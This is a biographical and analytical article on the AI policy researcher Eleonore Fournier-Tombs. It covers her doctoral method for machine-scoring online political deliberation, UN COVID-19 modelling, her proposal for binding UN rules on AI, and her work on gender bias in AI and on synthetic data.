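# Eleonore Fournier-Tombs: education, career and writing on AI

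## Education, first UN posts and the doctorate on online debate, to 2018

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs is a data scientist and writer on AI policy who has been Chief AI Officer of New York State since January 2026. StateScoop, a news site that covers technology in state government, reported the appointment on 12 January 2026, and Carnegie Council's *Eleonore Fournier-Tombs* profile lists her under that title. For most of her earlier career she worked for the United Nations (UN), most recently at United Nations University (UNU), the UN's research organisation, which has institutes in a dozen countries and mostly produces policy research.

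### Degrees and first posts

Fournier-Tombs has a BA from McGill University in Montreal, an MSc from the School of Oriental and African Studies (SOAS) in London, a Master of Information from the University of Toronto and a PhD from the University of Geneva. Her staff profile at the UNU Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR), *Eleonore Fournier-Tombs*, lists these degrees and outlines her early career.

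Her first post in that outline was at the UN's Office of Information and Communications Technology, where she worked on Rio+20, the UN conference on sustainable development held in Rio de Janeiro in June 2012. The work won her a UN21 Award, a prize for UN staff, from then Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon. The profile dates the award to 2012. A 2023 news item from UNU-CPR dates it to 2021, but also names Ban as Secretary-General at the time. The 2021 date must be a mistake, probably two swapped digits, because Ban left office at the end of 2016.

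From 2012 to 2015 Fournier-Tombs managed data and online communications for the Human Development Report Office, the part of the UN Development Programme that compiles the Human Development Index. The index ranks countries by income, schooling and life expectancy. A conference biography, *Eleonore Fournier-Tombs*, also lists an undated post as senior data scientist at RedOwl, a security analytics firm that is now part of Forcepoint.

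Fournier-Tombs worked on her doctorate from 2015 to 2018. Her thesis was built on machine learning, but Université de Genève's *Soutenance de thèse Eleonore Fournier-Tombs* (2018), the public notice of the thesis defence, gives the field as social sciences, with a specialism in information systems and service science. She defended the thesis on 22 June 2018. Giovanna Di Marzo Serugendo of Geneva supervised it, and the jury of six included André Bächtiger, a political scientist at Stuttgart who had helped to devise the measure on which it was based.

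### The Discourse Quality Index

That measure is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), a coding scheme for political speech. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, built it to measure deliberation, by which they mean political discussion in which people listen to one another, give reasons for their positions, show respect and are willing to change their minds. The idea comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept its consequences, and that open argument is the way to find such rules.

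Habermas also required sincerity, but Steenbergen and colleagues left it out of their score because a coder cannot tell whether speakers mean what they say. That left seven indicators that a coder can look for in a text. One of them, participation, records whether somebody interrupted the speaker, which makes little sense for a Facebook comment. Without it, six indicators remain, and their codes add up to at most 14 points.

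The table lists the six indicators. Its last column gives the scores for a remark by David Rendel, a Liberal Democrat, in the 1998 British parliamentary debate on which Steenbergen and colleagues tried out their scheme. Rendel was arguing for the separate taxation of men and women. He said that women abused at home can find it hard to leave, and that "separate taxation helps women to have the courage to move out".

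| Indicator | Points | Lowest code | Highest code | Rendel's remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0–3 | A demand with no reason | At least two complete justifications | 2 |
| Content of justification | 0–2 | Appeal to a group's interest | Appeal to the common good, or to helping the worst off | 2 |
| Respect toward groups | 0–2 | Only negative statements | At least one positive statement | 1 |
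| Respect toward demands | 0–2 | Only negative statements | At least one positive statement | Does not apply |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 0–3 | Ignores them | Acknowledges and values them | Does not apply |
| Constructive politics | 0–2 | Holds to a fixed position | Offers a compromise that fits the agenda | 0 |

Steenbergen and colleagues assigned two of these scores themselves. They gave a 2 for justification because Rendel links the policy to its effect in one complete step, and a 0 for constructive politics, as they did for every speech in that debate. The other scores are interpretations of their instructions, and another reader could disagree with them. The score for content is 2 because abused women plausibly count among the worst off. The 1 is because Rendel is polite about women without praising them.

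The total is 5 out of a possible 14, but another coder could easily have reached a different score. Rendel seems to be adding a reason to the previous speaker's case, and under the 2003 instructions coders don't score respect toward demands when a speaker plainly agrees with the demand. The total would be 6 if a coder gave the remark 1 point for implicit respect, or 3 if the coder saw only a group interest in it.

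Steenbergen and colleagues score respect toward counterarguments only where there are counterarguments to answer. If a blank score counts as zero, a comment that nobody has yet opposed can reach at most 11, or 9 if respect toward demands is also blank. High scores will then be rare for reasons that have little to do with how well people write.

Adding the six indicators together is also open to question. Steenbergen and colleagues wanted to combine only indicators that rise and fall together. In their trial, level of justification, appeals to the common good and respect toward groups did so strongly, but respect toward demands moved in the opposite direction. This is weak evidence against combining them all, because they could check only nine speeches and suggested that the combative British system might be the cause. Still, a single total out of 14 assumes that all six rise and fall together,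 which the original study did not find.

A total also does not show by itself whether a comment is good or bad. Bächtiger and Lindell observe that research on deliberation has produced no threshold values for high or low quality. Anyone who sorts scores into categories such as low, medium and high therefore has to choose the cut-offs, and that choice changes the share of comments rated "high".

### From hand coding to prediction

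Hand coding is slow. In the 1998 trial, two coders read a debate of about five hours, scored 56 speeches separately, and then met to resolve their differences. A politician's Facebook page can collect more than 56 comments in an afternoon. In *DelibAnalysis*, Fournier-Tombs (2018) proposed a method for large collections of this kind and tested it on exchanges between politicians and the public in Canada, the US and the UK, taken from Facebook and blogs.

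The method, DelibAnalysis, has two parts. One predicts the quality of a comment, and the other identifies its topic.

To assess quality, a person first scores a sample of comments by hand. The scored comments are then used to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new items into categories. Fournier-Tombs used a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about measurable features of a comment, such as whether it exceeds a certain length, that ends in a quality rating. A single tree tends to fit the quirks of its examples too closely. In a random forest, each tree is built from a different random draw of the labelled comments, and each question is selected from a random subset of the features. The trees therefore make different mistakes, many of which cancel out when the forest takes the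 majority rating. Once trained, the forest can label any number of new comments without further human effort.

The forest learns which surface features tended to go with each hand-assigned category and predicts the category from those features. It does not identify a justification and check whether the inference is complete.

The topics need no hand labels. Here Fournier-Tombs turned each comment into a list of numbers, one for each word, with a weighting called term frequency–inverse document frequency. In its usual form the weight of a word in a comment is

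weight = (times the word occurs in the comment) × log(number of comments ÷ number of comments containing the word).

In a collection of 1,000 comments, a word that appears in all of them scores log(1), which is zero, however often it is repeated. A word that appears in only ten comments scores log(100), about 4.6, for each use. This scoring removes common words such as "the" and gives more weight to distinctive ones such as "pipeline".

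A procedure called k-means then groups the comments. The researcher picks the number of groups, k, so the number of topics is partly the researcher's decision. The program places k centres among the comments, assigns each comment to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its comments, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Comments that share distinctive words end up together, and a person can identify each group's topic from its most heavily weighted words. Fournier-Tombs calls the approach semi-automated, which is fair, since it relies on hand scoring and on a person to interpret the groups.

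### How to judge such a classifier

Researchers usually test a classifier by holding back some of the hand-scored comments, having the program predict their scores and counting how often it is right. The percentage alone can mislead, because a program may often be right just by always giving the most common score. In the 1998 debate, all 56 speeches got a 0 for constructive politics, so a program that always answered 0 would have been right every time.

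Steenbergen and colleagues met the same problem when they compared their two coders, and they reported a statistic that corrects for it, Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The coders agreed 89.3% of the time on both respect toward demands and respect toward counterarguments. But kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.84 for demands and only 0.56 for counterarguments. Few speeches had a counterargument to address, so two coders who mostly wrote "does not apply" would have agreed about three-quarters of the time by chance, compared with a little under a third for demands. A classifier's accuracy also needs to be corrected for chance agreement to be informative.

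Rare categories are a separate difficulty. A classifier can learn to recognise only what its examples contain, and some of what deliberation requires may hardly occur in them. Nobody in the 1998 debate proposed a compromise, so a program trained on those 56 speeches would have no example of one to learn from. This is a problem for a tool meant to study deliberation, because researchers would most like to find the comments that come closest to the ideal.

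The quality of the labels is a further limit, because any unreliability in human scores carries over to a classifier trained on them. In the 1998 debate the two coders, who had both helped create the scheme, agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or 91.5%. A third of the 504 judgements concerned points on which every speech got the same code, and without these, agreement falls to 87%. On level of justification, arguably the most important measure, it was 73%. Facebook comments are shorter and sloppier than House of Commons speeches, and there is no reason to think they are easier to score.

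It also matters which features a random forest relies on. Length may well predict quality, and using it is defensible up to a point. Two complete justifications take more words than none, so long comments will score higher on average. But a forest that relies on length will tend to score a long rant too high and a short, well-aimed reply too low.

The platform would be a riskier feature to use, because one aim of the thesis was to find differences between platforms. A classifier that has learned to associate Facebook with poor comments may put a Facebook comment in a lower category than the same words would get elsewhere. The model would then create some of the gap between platforms. Comparing hand-scored comments avoids this, as does training a forest without the platform as a feature.

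A classifier that makes many mistakes can still give a fair picture of a debate too large for anyone to read, if the mistakes run in both directions and roughly cancel. Mistakes tied to the platform all run in one direction, so collecting more comments does not remove them. When the classifier judges a single comment, there are no other mistakes to offset an error.

### Publication and later measures

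Fournier-Tombs and Di Marzo Serugendo published the method in the *Journal of Information Science* in 2019. By then Fournier-Tombs had taken it to McGill, where, as a postdoctoral fellow, she applied it to debates in the legislatures of northern Canada.

Other researchers have since tried to score deliberation with newer tools. The most similar is *AQuA* (2024). Like the DQI, it adds several indicators into one total for each post, but it uses large language models and draws on the judgements of non-experts as well as experts. According to the paper, the score keeps the information about the separate aspects of deliberation. This answers one complaint about using only a total, which is that a well-argued but insulting comment can get the same score as a courteous but empty one.

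A comparison by Stolwijk, Boukes and colleagues (2025), *Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality of online political discussion?*, is a better benchmark for the thesis. They ran more than 50 automated measures on 3,862 hand-coded comments on news videos from YouTube and Twitter. The measures ranged from word lists and conventional machine learning to transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models) and generative models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They assessed interactivity, diversity, rationality and incivility separately rather than as one total. These four qualities were again taken from Habermas.

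The newer methods did better overall, as Stolwijk and colleagues had expected. A random forest is a conventional machine learning method, so anyone starting the Geneva project now would probably choose a different classifier. But the size of the advantage depended heavily on which quality was being measured, and models of the same generation differed a good deal. Researchers therefore still have to test even a modern model on the specific quality they want to measure, using comments that people have scored.

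## Humanitarian data science, Ottawa and the case for UN rules on AI, 2018–2022

Between 2018 and 2022 Fournier-Tombs worked for the UN, the World Bank and three Canadian universities, often for several of them at once. UNU-CPR says the McGill fellowship came straight after the doctorate, but gives no exact dates for it. It lists a post as data scientist from 2018 to 2020 at the Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA), which organises the international response to wars and disasters. In 2020 and 2021 Fournier-Tombs was a consultant to the World Bank on crisis and disaster risk finance. The work covered COVID-19, food insecurity and conflict, according to a biography from that period, and included climate policy research on Afghanistan, Morocco and Jamaica.

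In 2021 Fournier-Tombs became an adjunct professor at the University of Ottawa's Faculty of Law and founded the Inclusive Technology Lab there. The lab is part of the Research Chair on Accountable AI in a Global Context, held by the law professor Céline Castets-Renard, and the chair's website lists Fournier-Tombs as its coordinator. The two had already written *COVID-19 and Accountable Artificial Intelligence in a Global Context* (2020), a chapter in a book on the law and ethics of the pandemic. Fournier-Tombs also lectured at McGill and the Université de Montréal on data science and on new technologies in international work. Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, still listed the Ottawa professorship after Fournier-Tombs moved to UNU-CPR.

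### A COVID-19 model for six countries in crisis

UNU-CPR credits Fournier-Tombs with a notable contribution at OCHA to modelling COVID-19 in countries with humanitarian crises. The main COVID-19 model from OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data was OCHA-Bucky, which the Centre developed with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. It is impossible to tell how much of the model was Fournier-Tombs's work. She is not among the 15 contributors named in its methodology, which the Centre issued in October 2020. She may have worked on an early version before leaving for the World Bank, or on something else.

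OCHA-Bucky forecast cases, hospitalisations and deaths two or four weeks ahead in Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Iraq, Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan. The developers kept the horizon short because projections made in the first months of the pandemic had gone out of date. *OCHA-Bucky* (2020), the Centre for Humanitarian Data's public announcement of the model, gives the example of Somalia, where each infection at first led to about three more. By late April 2020 the number was much lower, and projections from February and March no longer applied.

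The forecasts were meant to inform decisions such as where to set up treatment centres, send protective equipment and do more prevention, according to the Rockefeller Foundation, which gave $500,000 for the work. A national total is little help with these decisions, so the model also produced regional forecasts. In Iraq, these showed that most of a national spike came from Baghdad and a few governorates in the northeast.

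The model divides each district's population by age. People start as susceptible, become exposed when they catch the virus, then become infectious, and either recover or die. Infectious people may have no symptoms, mild symptoms or a severe illness that needs hospital care. The model uses travel data to link the districts and social contact data to link the age groups. It represents school closures and mask rules as fewer contacts or a lower rate of transmission. The program runs the simulation many times with slightly different inputs, and the range of results shows how uncertain the forecast is.

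Official case counts in these countries missed most infections, so the model also had to estimate how many. It used deaths to do this:

share of cases reported = expected deaths per case ÷ recorded deaths per reported case.

The expected death rate comes from US estimates of 0.05% of cases under age 50, 0.2% from 50 to 64 and 1.3% from 65 up. In a region where 80% of people are under 50, 15% are 50 to 64 and 5% are older, the expected rate is 0.135%. If the records show 2.7 deaths per 100 reported cases, the model assumes that 5% of cases are reported (0.135 ÷ 2.7), or 20 real cases for each one on record.

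This works only if deaths are easier to count than cases. Suppose clinics record one case in 20 and one death in 20. The recorded death rate then equals the true one, and the formula wrongly gives a reporting rate of 100%. Poor hospitals cause the opposite error. Where patients die for lack of oxygen, the true death rate is above the US figure, and the formula overstates the number of hidden cases. Both errors are likely in a country at war, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

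The announcement included no comparison of earlier forecasts with actual outcomes, so it is hard to judge how accurate the model was. The Centre planned to submit the model for technical and ethical review under its own Peer Review Framework, a voluntary procedure for checking models. Fournier-Tombs soon argued that such procedures were not enough.

### Debate in three northern legislatures

The McGill project extended machine scoring of debate from Facebook to legislative speeches. *Big data and democratic speech* (Fournier-Tombs and MacKenzie, 2021) described techniques for predicting the deliberative quality of speeches in the legislatures of Yukon, the Northwest Territories and Nunavut. As in the Geneva thesis, the program learns from hand-scored examples. The aim was to compare hundreds of thousands of speeches made since Nunavut was created in 1999. At two minutes a speech, scoring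 300,000 speeches by hand would take one coder about five years of full-time work.

The three territories make a good comparison because Yukon has political parties, while the Northwest Territories and Nunavut have consensus government, in which members sit as independents and choose the premier from among themselves. If party competition makes debate worse, debate ought to be worse in Yukon. But the 2021 article was meant to demonstrate the method, and Fournier-Tombs and MacKenzie left the comparison to a larger study.

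Mistakes that fall mostly in one legislature would distort that comparison, as mistakes tied to a platform would have done in the thesis. This is a real risk because many members in Nunavut speak Inuktitut, and the English record of their speeches is an interpreter's version. A program trained on English text would partly score the interpreter's wording. Hand-scoring a sample from each legislature and reporting the errors separately would show whether this is a problem.

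Rare scores have too few examples here too. *Scaling up Discourse Quality Annotation for Political Science* found that simple data augmentation, which makes extra training examples out of existing ones, eased this shortage. Augmentation probably helps less with a quality that the coders never saw.

### Senegal and Mali

At Ottawa, Fournier-Tombs was among the recipients of a grant for research on AI and COVID-19 in Senegal and Mali. The International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries, provided the money under a programme it ran with Sweden's aid agency. Pandemic PACT's *Using artificial intelligence to combat COVID-19 in Senegal and Mali*, an entry in a database of research grants, lists the grant at about US$949,000 for 2020 to 2023. Sylvain Faye of Université Cheikh Anta Diop in Dakar led the project, with a partner organisation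 in Bamako. The launch webinar took place on 20 January 2021.

The researchers objected to how African governments had imported both epidemic models and control measures from richer countries. According to the Research Chair on Accountable AI in a Global Context, their work was to model the epidemic taking local social conditions into account, and to study whether people in the two countries would accept contact-tracing apps and similar tools and whether the tools respected their rights. OCHA-Bucky is a fair example of what worried them because it used US death rates, although its developers had added local risk factors such as food insecurity.

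### The case for an internal regulation

In 2021 Fournier-Tombs published an article in the journal *Big Data & Society* that called for the UN to set binding rules for its own use of AI. She also wrote a shorter version for The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, and The Next Web republished it as *Why the United Nations urgently needs its own regulation for AI* (2021). She wrote in response to the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI law, which later became the EU's AI Act.

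Fournier-Tombs began with the claim that UN agencies use more and more AI. The examples included several UN laboratories, a biometric database of 7.1 million refugees at the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), and the World Food Programme's US$45 million contract with Palantir, an American data analysis company. The piece also values a 2014 contract between Palantir and the US immigration authorities at $20 billion. That figure is plainly wrong, since the company's entire revenue in 2020 was about $1.1 billion, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

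Later figures support the claim about growth. UN bodies reported 406 AI projects in 2023 and 729 in 2024, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Some of that 80% rise may just reflect better reporting. Smith's *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises* (January 2026) described agencies turning to AI as their money ran short, which is also when they are least likely to pay for careful checks.

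Fournier-Tombs next argued that some of these uses would count as high risk under the Commission's proposal. Her examples were biometric identification, decisions on who qualifies for public assistance, and the dispatch of emergency services. This is the strongest part of the case, because a wrong biometric match can leave a refugee family without its food ration and with nowhere else to go. But it supports strict rules only for those uses, not for everything the UN does with AI.

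She also wrote that the proposal did not apply to international organisations, which was too broad. The draft exempted them only when they used AI under agreements with the EU or its member states on law enforcement and judicial cooperation. The UN's legal immunity is what shields it from European regulators. That immunity also protects it from national courts, so the gap Fournier-Tombs identified was real and arguably wider than she suggested.

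Finally, Fournier-Tombs argued that without an official route to approval, data scientists have to persuade colleagues one by one that their tools are sound, and good tools are abandoned as a result. An authorisation process would remove that need. She compared the Commission's plan to the approval of a new drug or car, with developers submitting a file on their data, accuracy, privacy and risk of discrimination. But under the 2021 draft, most developers of high-risk systems would have assessed their own compliance, with outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems. Self-assessment is unlikely to reassure a sceptical field office, so for an authorisation process to build trust, the UN would need to make it stricter than the Commission model it was supposed to copy.

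The journal article added that UN rules might influence national ones, much as EU rules spread through the "Brussels effect", in which companies around the world follow them to keep access to the European market. The comparison is weak because the UN has no such market to offer. It buys a lot of software, and its rules could change what suppliers such as Palantir build, but this gives it much less influence than the EU has.

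### The Jetson example

Fournier-Tombs used Project Jetson as an example of how a useful tool can stall. The project was a UNHCR experiment in forecasting how many displaced people would arrive in each region of Somalia. According to UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation lab, its inputs were conflict events and deaths, wages and prices, unusual weather and past movements of people. UNHCR tried several machine learning models and displayed the predictions of the best three next to the historical arrivals. UN Global Pulse later helped extend the forecasts from one month to three.

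Better warning would let an agency move food and shelter before people arrive. UNHCR's *Project Jetson* lists plans for new regions and a version that field offices could install themselves. By June 2021, though, Fournier-Tombs could find no sign of an update since 2019. She thought Jetson was unlikely to enter regular use unless a new regulatory system certified it.

This has some support in UNHCR's disclaimer for the project, under which users relied on analysis from its predictions at their own risk. An official who moves supplies based on such a forecast takes all the blame if it is wrong, and certification would spread that responsibility.

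Jetson may have stopped for reasons other than a lack of rules. Experiments also end because money runs out, key staff leave or the forecasts are not good enough, and Fournier-Tombs offered no evidence to distinguish between these causes. OCHA-Bucky counts somewhat against her explanation, since country offices regularly received its forecasts without any binding rules. But it had advantages that Jetson may have lacked, including a large grant and an emergency that created wide demand for forecasts.

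Jetson might not have qualified as high risk, because it predicted totals for whole regions and made no decisions about individuals. A regulation modelled on the Commission's draft could have excluded it, in which case it would have gone through no approval process and received no certificate. The UN could let developers of lower-risk tools apply for one voluntarily, but it would then need to decide how accurate a displacement forecast has to be, which is harder than writing the rule.

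### Who would enforce it

In the piece for The Conversation, Fournier-Tombs did not say who would grant authorisation or punish a breach. The UN has no central authority that could do either for the whole system. The Secretary-General can issue bulletins that bind the staff of the Secretariat, the UN's central administration. But UNHCR and the World Food Programme largely run their own affairs, and specialised agencies such as the World Health Organization have separate constitutions and governing bodies. Each of them would have to adopt a rule for it to apply across the UN.

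Discipline is the obvious sanction, but it works better against a careless employee than against an agency head who has decided to buy a risky system. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which covers most of the UN system, can't simply step in either. It can publish its findings but can't shut a system down, and its authority comes from evidence and credibility rather than binding instructions, according to an interview with its chair in UN Today (2026). The unit has a review of digital transformation in its 2026 programme.

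Donor governments may be the most realistic enforcers, because they can withhold money from an agency that ignores the rules. But the people affected by the systems would still have no part in enforcement. A refugee who loses aid because of a software error usually cannot sue the UN, so an internal regulation would do little for them unless it included a complaints procedure.

Fournier-Tombs dismissed existing ethics frameworks as "merely best practices with no means of enforcement", citing the Peer Review Framework of OCHA, where she had recently worked. Principles have the advantage that independent agencies can agree on them quickly, because they give up little by doing so. But a principle such as "do no harm" does not settle whether a particular biometric system should go ahead. Someone outside the project has to review the system and have the power to reject it, and without such a person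 even a binding regulation would not be much better than the principles.

### What the UN has adopted since

The UN started with principles. In September 2022 its Chief Executives Board, made up of the heads of UN agencies, endorsed the *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, led the drafting with the Secretariat's technology office, where Fournier-Tombs had once worked. They drew on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which was written for states.

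The UN later adopted firmer rules for parts of the problem. The United Nations' *Secretary-General’s Bulletins (SGBs)* lists a data protection and privacy policy for the Secretariat from March 2024, but no bulletin on AI up to the end of that year. The policy matters for AI because many of the worst risks involve personal records, but it does not cover the accuracy of forecasts.

The United Nations' *Updated UN Guidance on the Use of AI Tools at Work* (2025) made Microsoft's Copilot Chat the only free chatbot that Secretariat staff could use for work. Staff may enter confidential material but not strictly confidential material, and they remain responsible for checking the chatbot's output. The guidance has some force because it relies on older bulletins about computers and classified information, and disclosing sensitive information can count as misconduct.

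Parts of the UN system have also written their own rules. WHO's *Guidance on using Artificial Intelligence in the workplace* (2025) applies to all its staff and contractors, even when they work on personal devices. The UN operating procedure *The Use of AI Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026) covers synthetic images, video and sound, and cites the 2022 principles.

None of these documents sets up the authorisation process that Fournier-Tombs proposed. The most specific rules cover chatbots and synthetic media, whereas her 2021 examples were biometric registration and decisions about aid. For those uses, the 2022 principles are still the common standard across the UN, and any stricter rules are up to each agency.

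## Gender research and policy papers at United Nations University, 2022–2025

In 2022 Fournier-Tombs joined UNU Macau, an institute of United Nations University that studies digital technology and development. There she led a project on gender and AI in Southeast Asia, scheduled for April to December of that year (United Nations University, *Gender-based AI policy in Southeast Asia*, 2022). UNU Macau did the work for ITU's regional office, and the Australian government paid for it.

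By spring 2023 she had moved to UNU-CPR to lead a new programme called Anticipatory Action and Innovation. In humanitarian work, anticipatory action means responding to a forecast before the crisis arrives, for example by giving farmers cash ahead of a predicted drought. The programme's four priority areas were humanitarian response, peace and disarmament, health, and climate change. According to United Nations University's *UNU-CPR Strengthens its Foresight Capacity with Hiring of Senior Data Scientist*, its first topics were AI and the UN's women, peace and security agenda; ways to deliberate about what should follow the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030; and how misinformation affects elections in countries that are at war or recovering from one.

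The programme was meant to combine forecasting with policy advice, but the advice soon dominated. UNU-CPR lists five of her publications between September 2023 and April 2024. Four are briefs on AI or data policy, and the fifth is a working paper on whether the make-up of peacekeeping missions correlates with stability. ChatGPT was released a few months before the programme began, which probably explains much of the shift.

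### Gender and AI in four countries

Fournier-Tombs, Lee and colleagues studied Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines for *Gender-sensitive AI Policy in Southeast Asia* (2023). They read each country's AI strategy, reviewed earlier research and held 23 interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with officials, academics, companies and civil society groups. They discussed their results at workshops with some of the people concerned.

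They sorted AI's risks to women into three kinds, using the 1979 UN convention on discrimination against women. Discrimination means that someone gets a worse outcome, such as a rejected job application, because of the group they belong to. Stereotyping means repeating a generalised belief about a group, as when companies give obedient virtual assistants female voices. Exclusion means that women have little part in building AI, governing it or benefiting from it.

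Most of the examples of actual discrimination come from the United States, and the report handles them carelessly. It describes an Amazon recruiting program that removed candidates for phrases such as "captain of the female rugby team" or for having attended Barnard College. Reuters, its source, reported that the program marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The Reuters article gave a chess club as the example and did not name the colleges. The report also states that Apple's credit card gave men up to ten times as much credit as women in the same position. New York's financial regulator had investigated complaints about this and announced in March 2021, almost two years before the report, that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

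Fournier-Tombs and colleagues understate a third example in the report. They write that facial recognition used by companies such as Microsoft and Google was up to 35% more likely to misidentify women, particularly women of colour. The study they cite tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify people by gender. The worst program was wrong about 35% of the time for darker-skinned women and under 1% of the time for lighter-skinned men.

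Evidence from the four countries is thinner. Many interviewees knew only of pilot projects, especially in government, so they mostly described harms they feared. In Indonesia they worried that fingerprint checks would shut older people with wrinkled fingers out of public services. In Thailand they feared that traffickers would exploit social media recommendations to find migrants. There were fewer than six interviews per country, too few to show how common these harms are. One Indonesian interviewee pointed out that human recruiters also discriminate. A fair test of a recruiting program would therefore compare it with the people it replaces.

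The policy review is more convincing. All four governments mention ethics in their AI strategies, but none deals with gender in any depth. The Philippines ranked 19th globally for gender equality in the 2022 ranking the report uses, the best result in Asia, but left gender out of its AI roadmap. The Asian Development Bank later found the same gap in most national AI strategies across Asia and the Pacific, according to Global Government Forum's *Asian Development Bank calls on governments to harness AI for gender equality*.

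Fournier-Tombs and colleagues also looked for uses of AI that help women. A Thai police officer had developed Sis Bot, a chatbot that tells survivors of violence at any hour how to report a crime, preserve evidence and claim compensation. This seems useful in Thailand, where, by the report's figures, about 4,000 of 30,000 rapes a year are reported to the police. In Indonesia, the ride-hailing company Gojek began checking drivers' faces against their accounts after women complained of harassment by drivers. This example is less persuasive because the checks stop strangers from borrowing accounts, but according to the report, some harassment happened when the driver's name was known.

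The report ends with four recommendations. Each country would set up a committee or task force to assess high-risk uses of AI, starting from the list in the EU's draft law and adding local concerns, such as smart farming tools that women cannot get loans to buy. Each would also write guidelines on gender or add a gender section to its existing guidelines. Countries in the region would agree on technical standards for each stage of an AI system's life, and governments would invest in women's training, companies and role in policy. In the proposed assessment, developers identify the vulnerable groups, estimate the harm to each, explain how they will reduce it and submit the analysis for certification. In 2021, Fournier-Tombs had asked the UN to adopt a similar process for itself.

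### How a pronoun becomes a stereotype

The report's clearest example is a translation test that Fournier-Tombs and Castets-Renard ran in March 2021. They gave Google Translate and Microsoft's Bing Translator ten Chinese sentences written in Pinyin, which uses Roman letters. Each began with "ta", which can mean "he" or "she". The table shows the pronoun each program chose for five of the sentences.

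| Job or activity in the sentence | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer (*chengxu yuan*) | he | mistranslated |
| Secretary (*mishu*) | she | he |
| Working (*gongzuo*) | he | he |
| Washing clothes (*xi yifu*) | she | he |
| Looking after children (*zhaogu haizi*) | she | he |

Google's translations used "he" six times and "she" four times, with "she" appearing in the sentences about the secretary, laundry, child care and dancing. Microsoft's used "he" in all eight sentences it could translate.

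A translator working into English has to choose a pronoun, and a program usually picks whichever best fits the text it learned from. If 70% of the secretaries in that text are women, a program that always picks the likelier pronoun will write "she" for every secretary whose gender is unclear, not just for 70% of them. Microsoft's translations avoid linking women with housework, but they leave women out altogether, so a test has to check for both faults.

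Pinyin makes the problem look more common in Chinese than it is, because the usual written characters for "he" and "she" are different. Indonesian, Malay and Filipino would have been better choices, because their ordinary written pronouns do not show gender and they are the languages of three of the four countries in the study.

Fournier-Tombs and colleagues want developers to use data that distinguishes men from women, and to test and monitor their systems for bias at every stage. Testing would catch this fault, since anyone can feed a program gender-neutral sentences and count the pronouns in the translations. Better data would not fully fix it, because even if half the secretaries in the text were men, the program would still have to guess which pronoun to use. The simplest remedy is to show both translations, as Google began doing for some Turkish sentences in 2018.

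The proposed committee might never look at a translation program, because translation is not on the EU's high-risk list. Only the guidelines and technical standards would then cover such a program, and companies could ignore both unless governments made them compulsory.

### *Gender Reboot*

Later in 2023, Fournier-Tombs brought the subject to a wider audience with *Gender reboot*, a 168-page book from the academic publisher Palgrave Macmillan. It follows changes in gender norms in work, in self-image and safety, and in education. According to the description reproduced by The Living Library, an online collection on innovation in governance, she argues that problems in AI development may reflect older gender norms and that AI could also be used to promote equality. She develops these arguments through interviews and stories, including reflections on raising young children during the COVID-19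 pandemic. On a podcast listed in United Nations University's *AI, Gender Roles, and the Future of Equality*, she also discussed what companies could do about biased software.

According to the Southeast Asia report, women earn 35% of technology degrees in Indonesia but hold 22% of technology jobs. The report also says that in the Philippines, 73% of women with science and technology degrees were in the labour force in 2015, compared with about 93% of men, and that women's participation fell after age 25, when many begin to marry. More places for women on computing courses would not fix this alone, because employers also have to hire women and keep them after they have children.

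### Synthetic data

*The Use of Synthetic Data to Train AI Models* (Marwala, Fournier-Tombs and Stinckwich, 2023) examines synthetic data as one way to add data when women or whole countries are missing. Tshilidzi Marwala is the rector of UNU, and Serge Stinckwich is head of research at UNU Macau. Synthetic data is artificial data that reproduces some of the statistical properties of real data. Usually a generative model learns the patterns in a real dataset and then produces similar images, text or table rows.

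Marwala and colleagues see the greatest need for synthetic data in the Global South, where datasets often miss local languages, clothing and social conditions. Synthetic data can help when a country has some good records but too few, when collecting more would be expensive, or when privacy law stops a hospital from sharing its records.

They illustrate the benefit with invented numbers. A model trained on 20 men and 12 women is right 97% of the time for men and 65% for women. Adding synthetic data for eight more women makes the groups equal in size and raises accuracy for women to 85%. If developers tested the first model on a group with the original mix, its overall accuracy would be 85%, which hides its low accuracy for women. This is a good argument for reporting results separately by gender.

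It is a weaker argument for synthetic data. The eight extra women are generated from patterns in the original 12, so they mostly give those 12 more influence. A developer could do something similar by counting each real woman one and two-thirds times. If all 12 live in the capital, neither method will reveal much about women in villages. Marwala and colleagues recognise this danger and cite research in which artificial chest X-rays based on a narrow set of originals lacked variety too.

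They also note that a generator improves with more and better real data. Synthetic data will therefore tend to be worst where it is needed most. A country with few medical records has little data to train a generator on, and a generator trained on foreign patients may reproduce their patterns instead of local ones.

The brief also initially overstates the privacy benefits of synthetic data. It says that such data contains no information that could identify a person, but later warns that a generator can copy its training examples too closely. If a district has only one patient with a rare disease, a near-copy of that patient's record could identify them.

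Marwala and colleagues also worry about models that learn from the output of other models. As AI-generated text and images fill the internet, each generation of AI could inherit the errors of the last and eventually break down. The risk is greatest when synthetic data replaces real data. Most systems combine the two, according to UNU's later guidelines, de Wilde's *Recommendations on the use of synthetic data to train AI models*.

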